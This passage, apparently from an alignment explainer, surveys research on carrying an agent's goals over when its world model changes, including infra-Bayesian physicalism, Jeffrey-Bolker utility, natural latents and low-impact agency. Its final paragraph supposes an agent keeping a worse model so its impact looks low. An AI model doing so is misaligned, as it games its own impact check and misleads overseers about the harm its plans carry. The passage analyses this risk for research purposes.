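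*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives another exact condition, for ontologies that describe events by numerical features. A linear translation exists if each old feature is the same weighted sum of the new features in every possible course of events. For example, if an old model counts flushes and a new one counts winter and summer flushes separately, the old count is the sum of the new ones, so a goal of flushing as little as possible translates exactly.

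*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, proposes a single ontology for all agents. Each hypothesis can describe physical states in its own way, but a mathematical operation determines which computations the universe is running, and goals are about those computations. A comment on the paper explains that the theory solves the problem of identifying an ontology by asserting that this one is correct, and offers ways to translate other ontologies into it. In the original version, running more computations could never make the world worse by the agent's standards, a restriction that Kosoy called bizarre. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction with new definitions. An agent that cares about malaria would still need a way to tell which computations correspond to people with the disease.

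### When the old concept has no successor

An agent can value something that isn't a natural latent. The batch code in the earlier valve example isn't one, because it can't be inferred from a valve. Suppose an agent wants to use up the valves from batch 17 and then adopts a model that records only the makers. The new model predicts everything about the valves just as well, but the agent can't state its old goal in it.

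A commenter on *Which values are stable under ontology* argues that such losses do no harm. People who stop believing in something they valued may find that they really valued something related that does exist. For example, someone who valued faith in God might really have valued the sense of purpose it brought, and could pursue that directly. This is plausible for people, who can reflect on why they cared. An agent whose goal is only a table of utilities has no record of the reasons, so it can't tell whether its designer chose batch 17 because those valves were old or because they were faulty.

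Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) questions whether utility has to be a function of the world's most basic states. In an alternative theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent assigns values directly to propositions, such as "the pump is running". If it later divides a proposition into more specific cases, the probability-weighted average of their values must equal the original's value. The agent can therefore keep its old values without first finding the world's basic states. But the rule doesn't determine each case's value, so it doesn't settle how much better pumping 100 liters a minute is than pumping 50. Critics reply that a full solution would also have to specify the language of the propositions and how their values change as the agent learns.

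Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents also requires the two models to make the same predictions about the observables in question, and agents usually replace a model because its predictions were wrong. The agent gave up the four-square model because it wrongly predicted that three moves right from the left end would bring the agent to the right end. The theorem needs agreement only about a chosen pair of observables, so an agent can still apply it where the old model was accurate. It guarantees nothing about concepts that depended on the old model's mistakes, such as "the square three steps from the left end, which is also the right end".

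Even when a goal stays clearly defined, a better model can change how well a plan appears to meet it. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses agents that should change the world as little as possible beyond their task. Such an agent has to calculate its impact with its own imperfect model. A plan with 5,000 flushes looks harmless in the earlier model that left out the small chance of breaking the valve, but not once the agent learns about that chance. An agent that could influence its own learning would have an incentive to keep the worse model, in which its impact looks low. A theorem that holds the model fixed assumes the agent cannot do this.
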